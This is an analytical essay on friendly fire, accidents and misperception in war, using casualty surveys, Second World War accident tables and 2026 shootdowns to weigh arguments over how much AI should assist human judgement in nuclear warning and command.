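# How often military operations go wrong, and what that means for human control of nuclear weapons

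## The argument and its terms

On 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, air defences in Kuwait, a US ally, mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East.

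Military operations go wrong in several ways. Friendly fire is fire aimed at the enemy that hits one's own or allied forces. Accidents are crashes, collisions and unintended launches in which nobody deliberately fired at a target. Commanders also act on misperceptions, which are wrong beliefs about what the other side has done, can do or intends. The vocabulary is shifting a little. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* that the Pentagon dropped "friendly fire" in favour of "incorrect targeting" in December 2026, after one American aircraft brought down another near the Strait of Hormuz.

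These mistakes matter for nuclear weapons because the people and computers that watch for a nuclear attack would work under the same conditions. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI), the mistakes have become evidence in a dispute over how much of that work machines should do.

### Two arguments from the same record

The case for keeping nuclear decisions with people runs like this:

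1. Mistakes are common in war.
2. A nuclear crisis would probably arise during a war or close to one.
3. Some mistakes look like an attack.
4. A system that engineers built and tested in peacetime may take such a mistake at face value.
5. A person can doubt the warning, wait and ask.
6. So the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay with people.

The security scholar Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), supports several of these steps. Lin considers nuclear conflict much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to come as the first move. His example of a mistake that looks like an attack is from November 1979, when a training tape in an operational American warning computer set off a false alarm. A realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor readings would therefore almost certainly have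 reported a real attack, and that only a decision-maker able to look outside those readings could have recognized the alarm as false.

The example is a good one, but it proves slightly less than the argument needs. It shows the need for a check that doesn't rely on the corrupted data, which a second computer with its own data feed might provide. A person may add knowledge that nobody thought to build into the system, such as the state of relations between the two countries or a judgment that the attack makes no military sense. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, is the usual example.

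The rival argument starts from the same first premise:

1. Mistakes are common in war.
2. Tired, frightened, poorly trained or badly informed people made most of the mistakes on record.
3. Those weaknesses would be at their worst in a nuclear crisis, with minutes to decide.
4. A machine does not tire or panic, and it can compare far more data in the same time.
5. So machines might make fewer mistakes than people, and giving them more of the work could make nuclear war less likely.

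Recent cases fit this argument well. In December 2024, for example, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, where Houthi forces had been firing missiles and drones at ships. Martand Mishra (2025) reported in *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman* that the Navy's investigators blamed too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the carrier group. Peter Rautenbach (2022) applies the same idea to nuclear weapons in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, arguing that AI could sift intelligence far faster than an analyst, without anger, fear or prejudice, and so prevent a terrible error in a crisis. Rautenbach sees large benefits in the technology but also gives the main reason for caution, which is the fourth premise of the first argument. Nobody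 has data from a real nuclear attack, so much of the training material for such a system would have to come from simulation, and a system that does well in the laboratory can fail badly once conditions change.

The two conclusions are closer than they look. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire says that "AI has to be throughout our NC3 [nuclear command, control and communications] complex", above all in early warning, while the decision to use the weapons stays with the president. The disagreement is about the steps that come before that decision. It is not very urgent inside the Pentagon, at least for now. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

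### What Clausewitz wrote

Both camps can find support in Carl von Clausewitz's *On War*, published in 1832 after his death. Clausewitz, a Prussian officer, called war "the province of uncertainty" and reckoned that uncertainty hides three-fourths of the things on which action depends. He concluded that a commander needs a penetrating mind that can find the truth by judgement when facts are missing.

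Clausewitz's other famous idea is friction, the small failures and delays that make action in war harder than it looks on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He compared friction to the troubles of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey by evening, but finds no fresh horses at the post station, then meets hills, bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to find even a miserable bed. An army faces many more such troubles because it consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Danger and physical exertion make friction worse.

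The historian Eugenia Kiesling points out that the phrase "fog of war" does not appear in Clausewitz's *On War*, although military writers normally credit him with it. In the chapter on friction, fog is literal weather that hides the enemy, stops a battery from firing at the right moment and keeps a report from reaching the general. The nearest thing to the modern phrase is the passage about three-fourths of the factors in war being uncertain, where an older English translation has "clouds" and a modern one has "fog". Clausewitz also connected uncertainty with friction, calling the difficulty of seeing things correctly one of the greatest sources of friction. This matters for the debate about machines because better sensors can supply missing data, but on his account fear and fatigue also affect how people interpret the data they have.

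Clausewitz's short chapter on information bears most directly on warnings. He wrote that most reports in war are false, that timidity multiplies the falsehoods, and that people believe bad news more readily than good. A commander is lucky when reports contradict each other, because he then has to examine them more closely. The danger is greater when false reports seem to confirm each other and he hastily makes a decision that soon proves foolish. Clausewitz advised the commander to stand like a rock, and said that anyone without the temperament for this should make it a rule to lean towards hope rather than fear. This advice favours having a person who doubts alarms, but Clausewitz was describing a human failing, and a programmer could give a computer a standing rule to discount frightening reports.

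### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes the sensors, people, procedures and communication links that a country uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. Arrangements differ between countries, and governments keep much of the detail secret, but the sequence in the United States is roughly as follows.

Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars later track the missiles themselves. Officers at a warning centre assess whether the signals show an attack and how confident they are. If they cannot rule one out, they bring senior commanders and eventually the president into a conference, where advisers describe the sensor data and the options, and the president decides. In the next step, authentication, the president proves his or her identity with a code, staff turn the decision into a coded order, and the crews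 who receive it check it against their own codes before launching. Lin notes that in no known arrangement does a leader press a button that ignites the engines. The order passes through a chain of people, who must both get a genuine order to the weapons and prevent a launch without one.

Authentication confirms only who gave the order, so a president's order in response to a false alarm would pass every check. The people assessing the warning, the participants in the conference or the president therefore have to question it before he or she gives the order.

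A person in this sequence can be either "in the loop" or "on the loop". A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a person stops it. At the assessment step, an officer in the loop would have to confirm a computer's finding before any warning went out, whereas an officer on the loop could only cancel a warning that the computer was already sending. At the decision step, a president in the loop must give an order before anything happens, but a president on the loop would have to halt a launch that was already under way. If the person is asleep, cut off or dead, a launch goes ahead only when the system was designed to have a human on the loop.

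Several nuclear powers have promised to keep human control over nuclear use. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop at every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" suggests that the early steps count too, but Lin finds the scope of such promises unclear, particularly for the assessment of warnings. Lin also describes a system that would keep to the letter of a promise but defeat its purpose. In this system, AI handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation to the president. The president is still in the loop, but has only the information the machine has supplied and nobody to ask if in doubt. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias.

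The premise that a person can "doubt, wait and ask" depends on a country's force structure as well as on the person. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which creates pressure to launch them on warning, before the incoming weapons have exploded. Lin observes that a country without such missiles would not face that pressure, and Rautenbach recommends moving away from launch on warning so that leaders have more time to examine information from an AI.

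### Four kinds of escalation

A mistake causes harm on a nuclear scale only if it leads to escalation, meaning the conflict widens or intensifies. How the mistake leads to escalation affects which safeguard could stop it.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a technical fault that launches a missile. It also includes a launch in response to a false alarm, because nobody intended the alarm, even though the leader means to give the order. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. Lin imagines an AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. The AI in this example has no control over nuclear weapons, and a human in the loop at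 the nuclear launch decision would not prevent the attack on the satellites.

Unauthorised escalation would occur if, for example, a crew with physical control of a weapon fired it without an order from the national leader. Codes and personnel screening guard against this. The US Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons and can disqualify them for reasons such as debts, drug misuse or security violations. Deliberate escalation requires no error. A state that had learned to locate its rival's missile submarines, perhaps with the help of AI, might choose to attempt a disarming first strike. Reducing mistakes would do little to prevent that, and both arguments largely omit it.

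### What numbers can settle

Some of the premises can be measured. Judging whether mistakes are common requires knowing their rate. The Associated Press lists three incidents since December 2024 in which American or allied forces shot down American jets. These show that friendly fire still happens to a very well-equipped force, but not how often it happens per flight or per casualty. Casualty surveys, which trace the cause of every wound and death in a defined fight, give both the number of friendly-fire casualties and the total. Historians can also count false alarms, but only from the records that governments have released. Experiments and the combat history of automated air defences offer some evidence on how machines respond to misleading signals, but neither reproduces a large nuclear attack, which no warning system has ever had to detect.

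The claim that a nuclear crisis would grow out of a war rests more on judgement, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. The estimate depends on reasoning about motives and on close calls, which are events that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Evidence about human doubt has the same weakness, and it is also biased because every false alarm available for study ended without a nuclear launch. These cases cannot show how often doubt would fail to prevent a launch, or how often a sceptical officer would dismiss a real attack.

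The claim that people made most of the mistakes depends on how analysts classify them. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the aircraft's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and the battery's crew apparently lacked both training and a necessary piece of equipment. One analyst could classify that as human error and another as equipment failure. Even if analysts agreed, the count would show only people's share of the mistakes, and where people make nearly all the decisions they will also make nearly all the mistakes, whether or not they are good at the job. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same task and the same information, then count both the false alarms they accepted as real and the real attacks they missed.

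Comparing how often people and machines make mistakes would not fully settle who ought to decide. Lin holds that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in decisions about nuclear weapons, and that people who feel no horror at the consequences are probably the wrong ones to make them. A reader who agrees may want a person in charge even if a machine misreads fewer warnings, but one who cares only about the number of mistaken launches will want to see the error rates first.

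## How many casualties are caused by one's own side

In the 1980s, American military writers' estimates of friendly fire were almost certainly far too low, usually about 2 percent of casualties (people killed or wounded). Their main source was *Amicicide* (1982), a study by Lieutenant Colonel Charles Shrader from the US Army's staff college. Shrader collected 269 incidents from the First World War to Vietnam and concluded that friendly fire accounted for "something less than 2 percent of all casualties in battle".

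### Where the 2 percent came from

In *Friendly Fire*, Sa'adah (1992), an Army doctor, traced the number to Alexandre Percin, a French general of the First World War who wanted to know how many French soldiers their own artillery had hit. A 1915 survey of rear hospitals found that French guns had hit 2.2 percent of the patients with artillery wounds. Percin applied that rate to all 3.3 million French artillery casualties of the war and estimated that French guns had hit about 75,000. He thought the rate "certainly far below reality", but used it because everyone in a bitter argument over blame would accept it. The US Infantry School later repeated the 75,000 in a textbook and left out his doubts. Shrader opened his study with Percin and arrived at nearly the same percentage.

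Shrader eventually withdrew the figure. He told the *Washington Post* in 1993 that it "wasn't by any means scientifically derived" and that he had worked quickly from limited material.

However careful the collector is, a collection of friendly-fire incidents can give only a minimum for the percentage of casualties caused by one's own side. It includes only the cases that somebody noticed, admitted and wrote down, and that a historian later found. The percentage is that count divided by all casualties of the war. An unrecognised friendly-fire casualty is still included in the total but is attributed to the enemy, so each missed case lowers the percentage.

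Records of friendly fire had many gaps. According to *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, casualty forms had no entry for friendly fire, and in Vietnam such cases were recorded under headings like "misadventure". Some people were too embarrassed to report what had happened. In 1758 George Washington's detachment and another British one fought each other on a foggy evening in Pennsylvania, and at least 13 men died. Washington left the circumstances out of his report the next day. Often the people involved never knew that the fire had come from their own side. After night fighting off Guadalcanal, the crew of the American cruiser *Atlanta* would have attributed 19 hits to the Japanese if the shells had not contained green dye. Each American ship used its own colour to mark where its shells fell, and the cruiser *San Francisco* used green.

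### What the casualty surveys found

Casualty surveys avoid many of these gaps, because the investigators trace the cause of every wound in a defined fight. Sa'adah found five from before the 1991 Gulf War. Some had been in print for 30 years, yet he could find no paper on friendly fire that mentioned them. The investigators were mostly studying wounds, weapons and body armour, so they had little reason to exaggerate friendly fire. They also required positive evidence before attributing a wound to an American weapon, and otherwise recorded the cause as hostile or unknown.

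The older surveys included some accidents. To make them comparable, Sa'adah recalculated their results under a narrow definition the Army adopted in 1991, which covers only weapons used with the intent to kill the enemy or destroy enemy equipment. The table gives his figures, along with the Pentagon's count for the Gulf War.

| Fight | How investigators identified friendly fire | Friendly-fire share |
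|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | A surgeon's record of every casualty, with interviews | 49 of 353 casualties (14%) |
| Bougainville, 1944 | Interviews, X-rays, examination of bullets and fragments | 209 of 1,778 casualties (12%) |
| Bougainville, autopsied deaths only | Autopsy | 22 of 91 deaths (24%) |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | Weapon types that normally only US or allied forces had | At least 667 of 6,156 weapon identifications (11%) |
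| Vietnam, autopsied deaths only | The same weapon types | At least 51 of 500 deaths (10%) |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Incident investigations, gun cameras, traces of uranium | 35 of 146 deaths (24%); 72 of 467 wounded (15%); 107 of 613 in all (17%) |

Captain James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon with an interest in body armour, began the series on his own initiative. He kept a diary of the casualties who reached his aid station during 18 days on the Pacific island of New Georgia and four months in Burma. The wounded had to pass through the station on their way to the rear, and after each campaign he had a month or two in a rest area to interview survivors. By his broad definition, American weapons caused 18 percent of 370 casualties. Sa'adah excluded 17 cases, including several weapon-cleaning accidents and a soldier killed by an ammunition case that had torn loose from its parachute, which lowered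 the share to 14 percent. Hopkins wrote at the time that higher command was probably unaware of the problem, and decades later he could not recall anyone asking him about it.

The Bougainville survey had much better resources. A team of surgeons, a pathologist and technicians worked at the hospital that received the wounded of two divisions, and weapons specialists identified what the surgeons removed. Friendly fire caused 15 percent of all the deaths under the narrow definition, but 24 percent of those the team autopsied. The autopsies may have found friendly fire that less thorough examinations missed. But the team autopsied the bodies that its workload and the condition of the remains allowed, not a random sample, so the higher figure may not hold for the rest.

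The Vietnam study, WDMET (Wound Data and Munitions Effectiveness), was the largest and least tidy. About 125 staff collected 5,993 cases but could not cover every casualty, and Sa'adah regards the collection more as a very large set of well-investigated incidents than as a true survey. The published tables also omit who fired, so to estimate friendly fire he added up the wounds from the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, artillery and the Claymore mine, all of which the enemy was very unlikely to have. This method leaves out all 1,406 casualties from hand grenades and mortars, because the tables do not separate American grenades and mortars from the enemy's.

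In the Gulf War, American tanks fired depleted uranium rounds, which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit, and some weapons carried cameras. Investigators could therefore prove cases they would have missed in earlier wars. Sa'adah still treats the totals as minimums, because he saw no sign that anyone had traced the cause of every casualty, and because the commanders who reported friendly fire could also be punished for it. However, the Office of Technology Assessment points out that the strictest definitions would class some of the incidents as accidents. Without the eight deaths from a malfunctioning Maverick missile and an artillery round that burst early, friendly fire's share of deaths drops from 24 to 20 percent.

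In *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* (1994), Colonel Kenneth Steinweg, another Army doctor, added smaller records to these surveys and estimated that friendly fire usually causes 10 to 15 percent of casualties. One record was the log of a regimental doctor in France in 1918, who attributed 8 of 82 casualties to friendly fire. Another covered the 1989 invasion of Panama, where friendly fire caused 3 of 23 American deaths and between 5 and 12 percent of the wounds.

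A Canadian brigadier made a comparable estimate for Operation Veritable, the British and Canadian offensive in the Rhineland in early 1945. He studied fragments removed from casualties and estimated that the Allies' own artillery had caused between 7 and 21 percent of the casualties. The military historian Dermot Rooney, quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion*, settles on about 15 percent, compared with 19 percent for German small arms. This is weaker evidence than the Bougainville survey, because the range is wide and Rooney could find the figures only in an appendix to a later book. The estimate covers only artillery, so any casualties from Allied rifles, tanks or aircraft would add to the total.

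### Objections to the surveys

The samples are small, and by a standard statistical calculation, chance alone could move the 14 percent from New Georgia and Burma by about 4 percentage points either way, and the 24 percent of autopsied deaths on Bougainville by about 9. The real uncertainty is larger because one badly aimed salvo can wound a dozen men, so the 49 friendly-fire casualties in Hopkins's record may have come from far fewer mistakes. Even generous margins of error would not bring either figure down to 2 percent, though, and Bougainville alone supplied nearly 1,800 cases.

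A more serious objection is that dense jungle may well have raised the rate in New Georgia, Burma and Bougainville, because units there could go for long periods without knowing exactly where they were. But the rate was also well above 2 percent in the Gulf War, which took place mostly in open desert, and in Veritable, which took place in the Rhineland.

Changing definitions matter less than one might expect. The narrow definition lowers Hopkins's figure from 18 to 14 percent and leaves Bougainville at 12.

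The Vietnam figure may count some enemy fire as friendly fire, because the Viet Cong used captured M16s. Steinweg checked this against a group of 56 deaths that pathologists had studied by type of bullet. M16 rounds had killed 11 of the men. The records attribute four of those deaths to friendly fire and one to an enemy sniper, and leave the other six unclear. So the enemy probably caused some of the 667 cases, but 11 percent would be an overestimate only if those cases outnumbered all the friendly grenade and mortar casualties that the method misses.

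According to the surveys, friendly fire caused roughly a tenth or more of the casualties in each of these fights. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that 15 to 20 percent may be normal, which is higher than most of the figures in its own table. The fights were not chosen to represent whole wars, and the evidence is getting old. Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, knows of no definitive study since the Second World War. In the 1990s, two analysts tried and failed to get a contract for a proper survey.

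### A percentage of what?

Friendly fire can make up a larger share of a force's casualties when the enemy does little damage, even if soldiers hit their own side no more often. In the Gulf War, friendly fire caused 107 of the 613 American casualties, or 17 percent. If other causes had produced 2,000 casualties instead of about 500, the same 107 would have been 5 percent of the total. The extreme case is Kiska, an island off Alaska that 35,000 American and Canadian troops invaded in fog in August 1943, expecting a hard fight against the Japanese. By Steinweg's account, there were no Japanese on the island, and friendly fire caused all the casualties, killing 28 men and wounding 50.

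For this reason, the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, in *Introduction and Historical Perspective* (1992), proposed dividing by all the casualties that American forces inflicted, on either side. It took 20,000 as a conservative number for the Iraqis and used a slightly different American total of 615:

- Share of American casualties: 107 ÷ 615 = 17 percent.
- Share of all casualties that American forces inflicted: 107 ÷ (20,000 + 107) = 0.5 percent.

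Both calculations are correct, but the 0.5 percent depends on how many casualties American forces inflicted on the Iraqis, which nobody knows well. If they inflicted 5,000, the result is 2 percent, and if they inflicted 100,000, it is 0.1 percent. Historians have the same trouble with other wars. One study of the Korean War produced ratios of enemy to friendly casualties that ranged from 3 to 1 to 1 to 1. Steinweg adds that Iraqi soldiers bombed 200 miles behind the front should not count when judging how well American ground troops chose their targets, because they were never targets for those troops. Sa'adah more harshly called such denominators "machines for the perpetual generation of dishonest reports".

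The share of American casualties is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on protecting soldiers, because it compares friendly fire with the other things that kill and wound them. Judging how accurately the force directed its fire requires the share of casualties inflicted, as far as anyone can estimate it. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the share of American casualties more appropriate for wars like the one in the Gulf, where the United States was likely to win and wanted to keep its losses low. For a war against an equal opponent, it preferred a comparison with enemy losses, because relative losses would help to decide who won.

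A third measure is how often someone who decides to shoot picks the wrong target, which is more informative for the dispute about human judgement. Combat records rarely show this, but exercises can. At the Army's National Training Center in California, soldiers fire lasers instead of ammunition and computers match shooters with targets. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that between 1986 and 1990, up to 11 percent of recorded attempts to engage a target were aimed at friendly vehicles, and about 5 percent of recorded hits were on friendly vehicles. In Steinweg's breakdown, the share of shots at friendly forces ranged from under 6 percent in one type of defence to 25 percent in deliberate attacks.

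An earlier analysis of 83 battles at the same centre attributed only about 1 percent of vehicle losses to friendly direct fire. The resident opposing force trained there all year and destroyed a great many of the visitors' vehicles, which made the friendly-fire share look small. Soldiers in an exercise also do not fear being killed. Error rates from the exercises do not carry over to a nuclear warning centre, because its staff see far fewer alarms than a gunner sees targets and have never seen a real attack.

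### Why people fire on their own side

Failure to recognise a target is often only the last step in a friendly fire incident. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced Army figures on 58 incidents of direct fire, in which the shooter can see the target, from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. The Army attributed 45 percent to poor coordination between units, 26 percent to misidentification and 19 percent to inexperience. It could not explain the remaining 10 percent.

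These percentages need careful reading because they cover only 58 cases and exclude artillery and most bombing, which together accounted for almost three-quarters of incidents in earlier 20th-century wars. They also give each incident a single cause, although causes can overlap. For example, a lost gunner who fires on a friendly tank has also failed to recognise it.

An incident in France on 9 July 1944 shows how the errors combine. Eight American tanks turned right instead of left at a junction and approached an American anti-tank company from the direction of the German lines, along a road where the company expected no friendly tanks. The company destroyed the leading tank, and the rest advanced, firing. At 400 yards the defenders realised their mistake and stopped firing. A sergeant stood up and waved, but the tanks kept shooting, and one fired at an American halftrack from 15 yards away.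 Better navigation, a radio message or a closer look could each have prevented or shortened the fight.

A chain like that can be broken in several places. In one computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared either when every unit knew exactly where the others were or when every shooter could identify targets perfectly. In 18 cases from the National Training Center, half of the shooters would have held fire if they had known where a neighbouring unit was, and another third if they had known the position of a single stray vehicle. Only the remaining sixth needed a device to tell friend from foe. This gives some support to people who want machines to do more of the work, because computers are good at tracking positions and passing them on.

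People can misidentify a target even when they see it clearly, because they expect to see something else. During the hunt for the German battleship *Bismarck*, torpedo bombers from the British carrier *Ark Royal* attacked the British cruiser *Sheffield* by mistake. The *Sheffield* looked nothing like the *Bismarck*, but the aircrews expected to find the *Bismarck* and thought they had. Only skilful steering saved the cruiser. The Office of Technology Assessment connects the attack with the psychological finding that people tend to guess what they are looking at and then search for evidence that confirms the guess.

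This case complicates the argument that people should judge nuclear warnings because they know things that sensors cannot detect. In Lin's example of the 1979 training tape, people need such outside knowledge to recognize a false alarm. But outside knowledge caused the error over the *Sheffield*, and a crew that knew nothing of the hunt might have looked at the ship more carefully.

In a near miss from the Gulf War, by contrast, a gunner caught the mistake in time. An American tank unit had radio confirmation that all of a neighbouring unit's vehicles were behind it. Two Iraqi tanks crossed its front and it destroyed them. Minutes later two more vehicles appeared, heading in the same direction, and everything suggested that they belonged to the same Iraqi group. One gunner noticed that their wheels glowed in his thermal sight, as the wheels of American infantry vehicles do, and called out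 to hold fire. They were the neighbouring unit's scouts, who had got ahead and were driving the wrong way. The gunner succeeded because he had evidence that did not depend on the mistaken radio report, and because he looked for it even though he already had a convincing explanation.

Friendly fire is harder to correct when the target shoots back. On Guam in August 1944, two American battalions fired mortar rounds to check their aim before settling down for the night. Some of each battalion's shells landed near the other, and both battalions mistook them for Japanese fire and fired back. The return fire seemed to confirm that an enemy was there, and tanks joined in. The fight ended partly because both battalions asked the same artillery unit to shell the other, and that unit, which had information from both sides, could tell what was happening.

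After the Gulf War, the Pentagon suggested that troops would make fewer friendly-fire mistakes as they gained experience. New troops do make them, and friendly fire caused both casualties of the first night on New Georgia. But Sa'adah found no evidence that the overall rate falls as a campaign goes on. *Analysis of Fratricide in United States Naval Surface and Submarine Forces* (Orloff, 1999) repeats figures from an earlier article, according to which three-quarters of the US Navy's friendly-fire incidents in the Second World War happened in 1945, after three years of war. The battle for Okinawa produced 22 of the 53. The Navy was also fighting much more by then, so these figures don't show that each ship became more likely to err, but they do make inexperience unlikely to be the main cause.

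The evidence on fatigue is stronger. Steinweg cites military research in which performance began to decline after 18 to 24 hours without sleep, then fell by about 25 percent for each further day awake. Complex mental work suffered first and manual work last, so an exhausted crew can load and fire almost as well as before while becoming worse at choosing targets. The case for machines relies partly on human weaknesses such as fatigue, which would be common in a long nuclear crisis.

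Extra caution can also lead to deaths. In a night battle off Cape Esperance in October 1942, the American admiral feared that his ships were hitting each other. He ordered them to stop firing for four minutes and to show their recognition lights. The Japanese admiral had also been holding back, thinking that his own side was shelling him, until the lights showed him where the Americans were. An enemy can also exploit hesitation. In January 1945, German tanks deliberately fired during an American barrage so that the Americans would blame their own guns and call it off, which they did. The American division later made a rule of finishing planned barrages whatever its forward units reported, which may have caused friendly fire. A warning officer faces a similar trade-off, since habitually doubting alarms would make it easier to miss a real attack.

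### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Three US F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026. Kuwait accepted responsibility after CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). In September, the US Congressional Research Service listed all three as losses to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

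It is less certain who fired. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 fighter launched three missiles and hit all three aircraft. Zougla's *Wall Street Journal* (2026), a Greek news report, says that the newspaper had three sources familiar with the first findings and that Reuters could not verify their account. A CENTCOM spokesman declined to comment on whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. The sources' account is compatible with the official one, because a country's air defences can include fighters. One source also said the Kuwaitis were on edge after an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port, when their radar showed jets flying towards them. If the sources are right, the shootdown had much in common with the attack on the *Sheffield* and offers little evidence about automated missile batteries.

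The F-16 that went down off Oman on 4 December 2026 is a newer and less settled case. CENTCOM at first said only that the cause was under investigation. On 6 December it announced a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces, according to Arora's *US F-16 pilot ejected near Strait of Hormuz after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The full investigation is still open. An unnamed US official confirmed in the Los Angeles Times' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after friendly fire by another U.S. aircraft* (2026) that American forces had fired on the jet. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether anything had hit it directly.

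The other details come from press accounts published before CENTCOM's preliminary assessment. The *New York Times* reported that the leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, with an Iranian air-defence missile as the alternative, according to *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026). The newspaper also reported that another American fighter might have mistaken the jet for an Iranian missile, according to *CENTCOM подтвердило, что американский F-16 был сбит в результате ошибочной атаки* (2026), a story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. CENTCOM's assessment neither confirms nor rules out that a second F-16 fired the shot or that the jet was mistaken for a missile.

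All seven people aboard the four aircraft survived, so a count of deaths would miss both incidents. In the Gulf War of 1991, by contrast, friendly fire brought down no aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed this to American control of the air, which was so complete that commanders could impose very restrictive rules on shooting. The Center for Army Lessons Learned credited the restraint of air-defence crews, and warned in 1992 that this restraint might not last against an enemy with a significant presence in the air. In both 2026 incidents, Iran had been launching drones and missiles.

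## Accidents without an attacker, and whether war makes them more frequent

Unlike friendly fire, crashes and collisions don't require anyone to shoot, and they can kill thousands of people far from any enemy. Between December 1941 and August 1945, US Army aircraft had 52,651 accidents inside the continental United States, which killed 14,903 people and wrecked 13,873 aircraft. These widely repeated totals come from Army Air Forces tables reproduced in the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011).

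Most of the accidents were minor. The tables include any flight that ended in death, serious injury or damage needing at least ten hours of labour to repair. Only 6,039 of the accidents, or 11 percent, killed anyone.

### Did the war raise the rate?

The number of accidents equals the accident rate per flying hour multiplied by the hours flown. A war adds many flying hours, so the number would rise even if flying became no more dangerous. In *Expect Rise in Air Accidents*, a newspaper report from the period of expansion, War Department officials said that the rate was the proper measure of pilots and equipment, and predicted that it would rise because the average pilot would have less experience.

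The yearly figures can test that prediction. Each year in the table ends in June. The figures up to 1940 include overseas flying, and the later ones cover only the continental United States.

| Year | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 flying hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Deaths per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 361 | 467 | 58 | 94 |
| 1930 | 468 | 144 | 11 | 16 |
| 1940 | 478 | 51 | 5 | 10 |
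| 1941 | 1,304 | 58 | 5 | 9 |
| 1942 | 5,612 | 74 | 8 | 14 |
| 1943 | 15,652 | 70 | 8 | 19 |
| 1944 | 20,883 | 54 | 6 | 14 |
| 1945 | 10,798 | 42 | 5 | 15 |

The officials were right for about two years, as the accident rate rose by 45 percent between 1940 and 1942. It then fell below its pre-war level by 1945. The number of accidents, however, was 44 times higher in 1944 than in 1940. Judging by the rates, flying hours grew about 41-fold, which accounts for almost all of that increase.

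In 1945 the rate of fatal accidents was back to 5, but deaths per hour were still one and a half times as high as in 1940. Fatal accidents killed 2.7 people on average, up from 2.0, and larger aircraft probably explain much of the increase. A fatal accident in a B-24 bomber killed between five and six people on average, compared with little more than one in a P-47 fighter.

Using 1940 as the baseline may make the war years look better than they should. The accident rate had fallen by almost two-thirds in the previous decade, and at that pace it would have reached about 30 by 1945, rather than the actual 42. But the decline had already slowed, with the rate falling only from 53 in 1939 to 51 in 1940, so nobody can say what it would have been after five more years of peace.

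The mix of aircraft also affects the overall accident rate. From 1942 to 1945 the P-39 fighter had 245 accidents per 100,000 flying hours and the B-17 bomber had 30, so moving hours from bombers to fighters would raise the average even if pilots flew just as well. The rate for most models fell steeply. The B-26 bomber went from 162 accidents per 100,000 hours in 1942 to 31 in 1945, and the P-40 fighter from 507 to 115. The tables do not show why the rates fell, but pilots, instructors and mechanics were all gaining experience with aircraft that had been new to them.

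A rate per person can give a different impression. According to TIME's *Army & Navy*, 13 of every 1,000 Army student pilots died in training before the war and 20 of every 1,000 during it. Part of the increase could have come from students flying more hours. The government's information office cited the size of the expansion, the inexperience of the new men and the faster aircraft.

These figures cover only flying at home, so they show how rapid mobilisation affected safety but not how fear, damage and enemy pressure affected the accident rate in the combat zones.

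### Deaths from causes other than the enemy

Deaths outside combat are a broader measure, because they include people on the ground and in the war zone. The Second World War figures below come from the Defense Department's table of America's principal wars and cover the whole Army, including its air forces. The other figures come from *Updated Death and Injury Rates of U.S. Military Personnel* (Goldberg 2014), a working paper by an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office.

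| War | Hostile deaths | Other deaths | Other deaths as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, US Army | 234,874 | 83,400 | 26% |
| Vietnam | 47,434 | 10,786 | 19% |
| Iraq, 2003–10 | 3,482 | 929 | 21% |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | About 1,800 | 498 | About 22% |

"Other deaths" includes illness, suicide and murder as well as accidents. It leaves out some accidents, because the Pentagon classes a death on the way to or from a combat mission as hostile. For Afghanistan, the count of hostile deaths covers eleven more months than the count of other deaths, but this makes little difference to the share.

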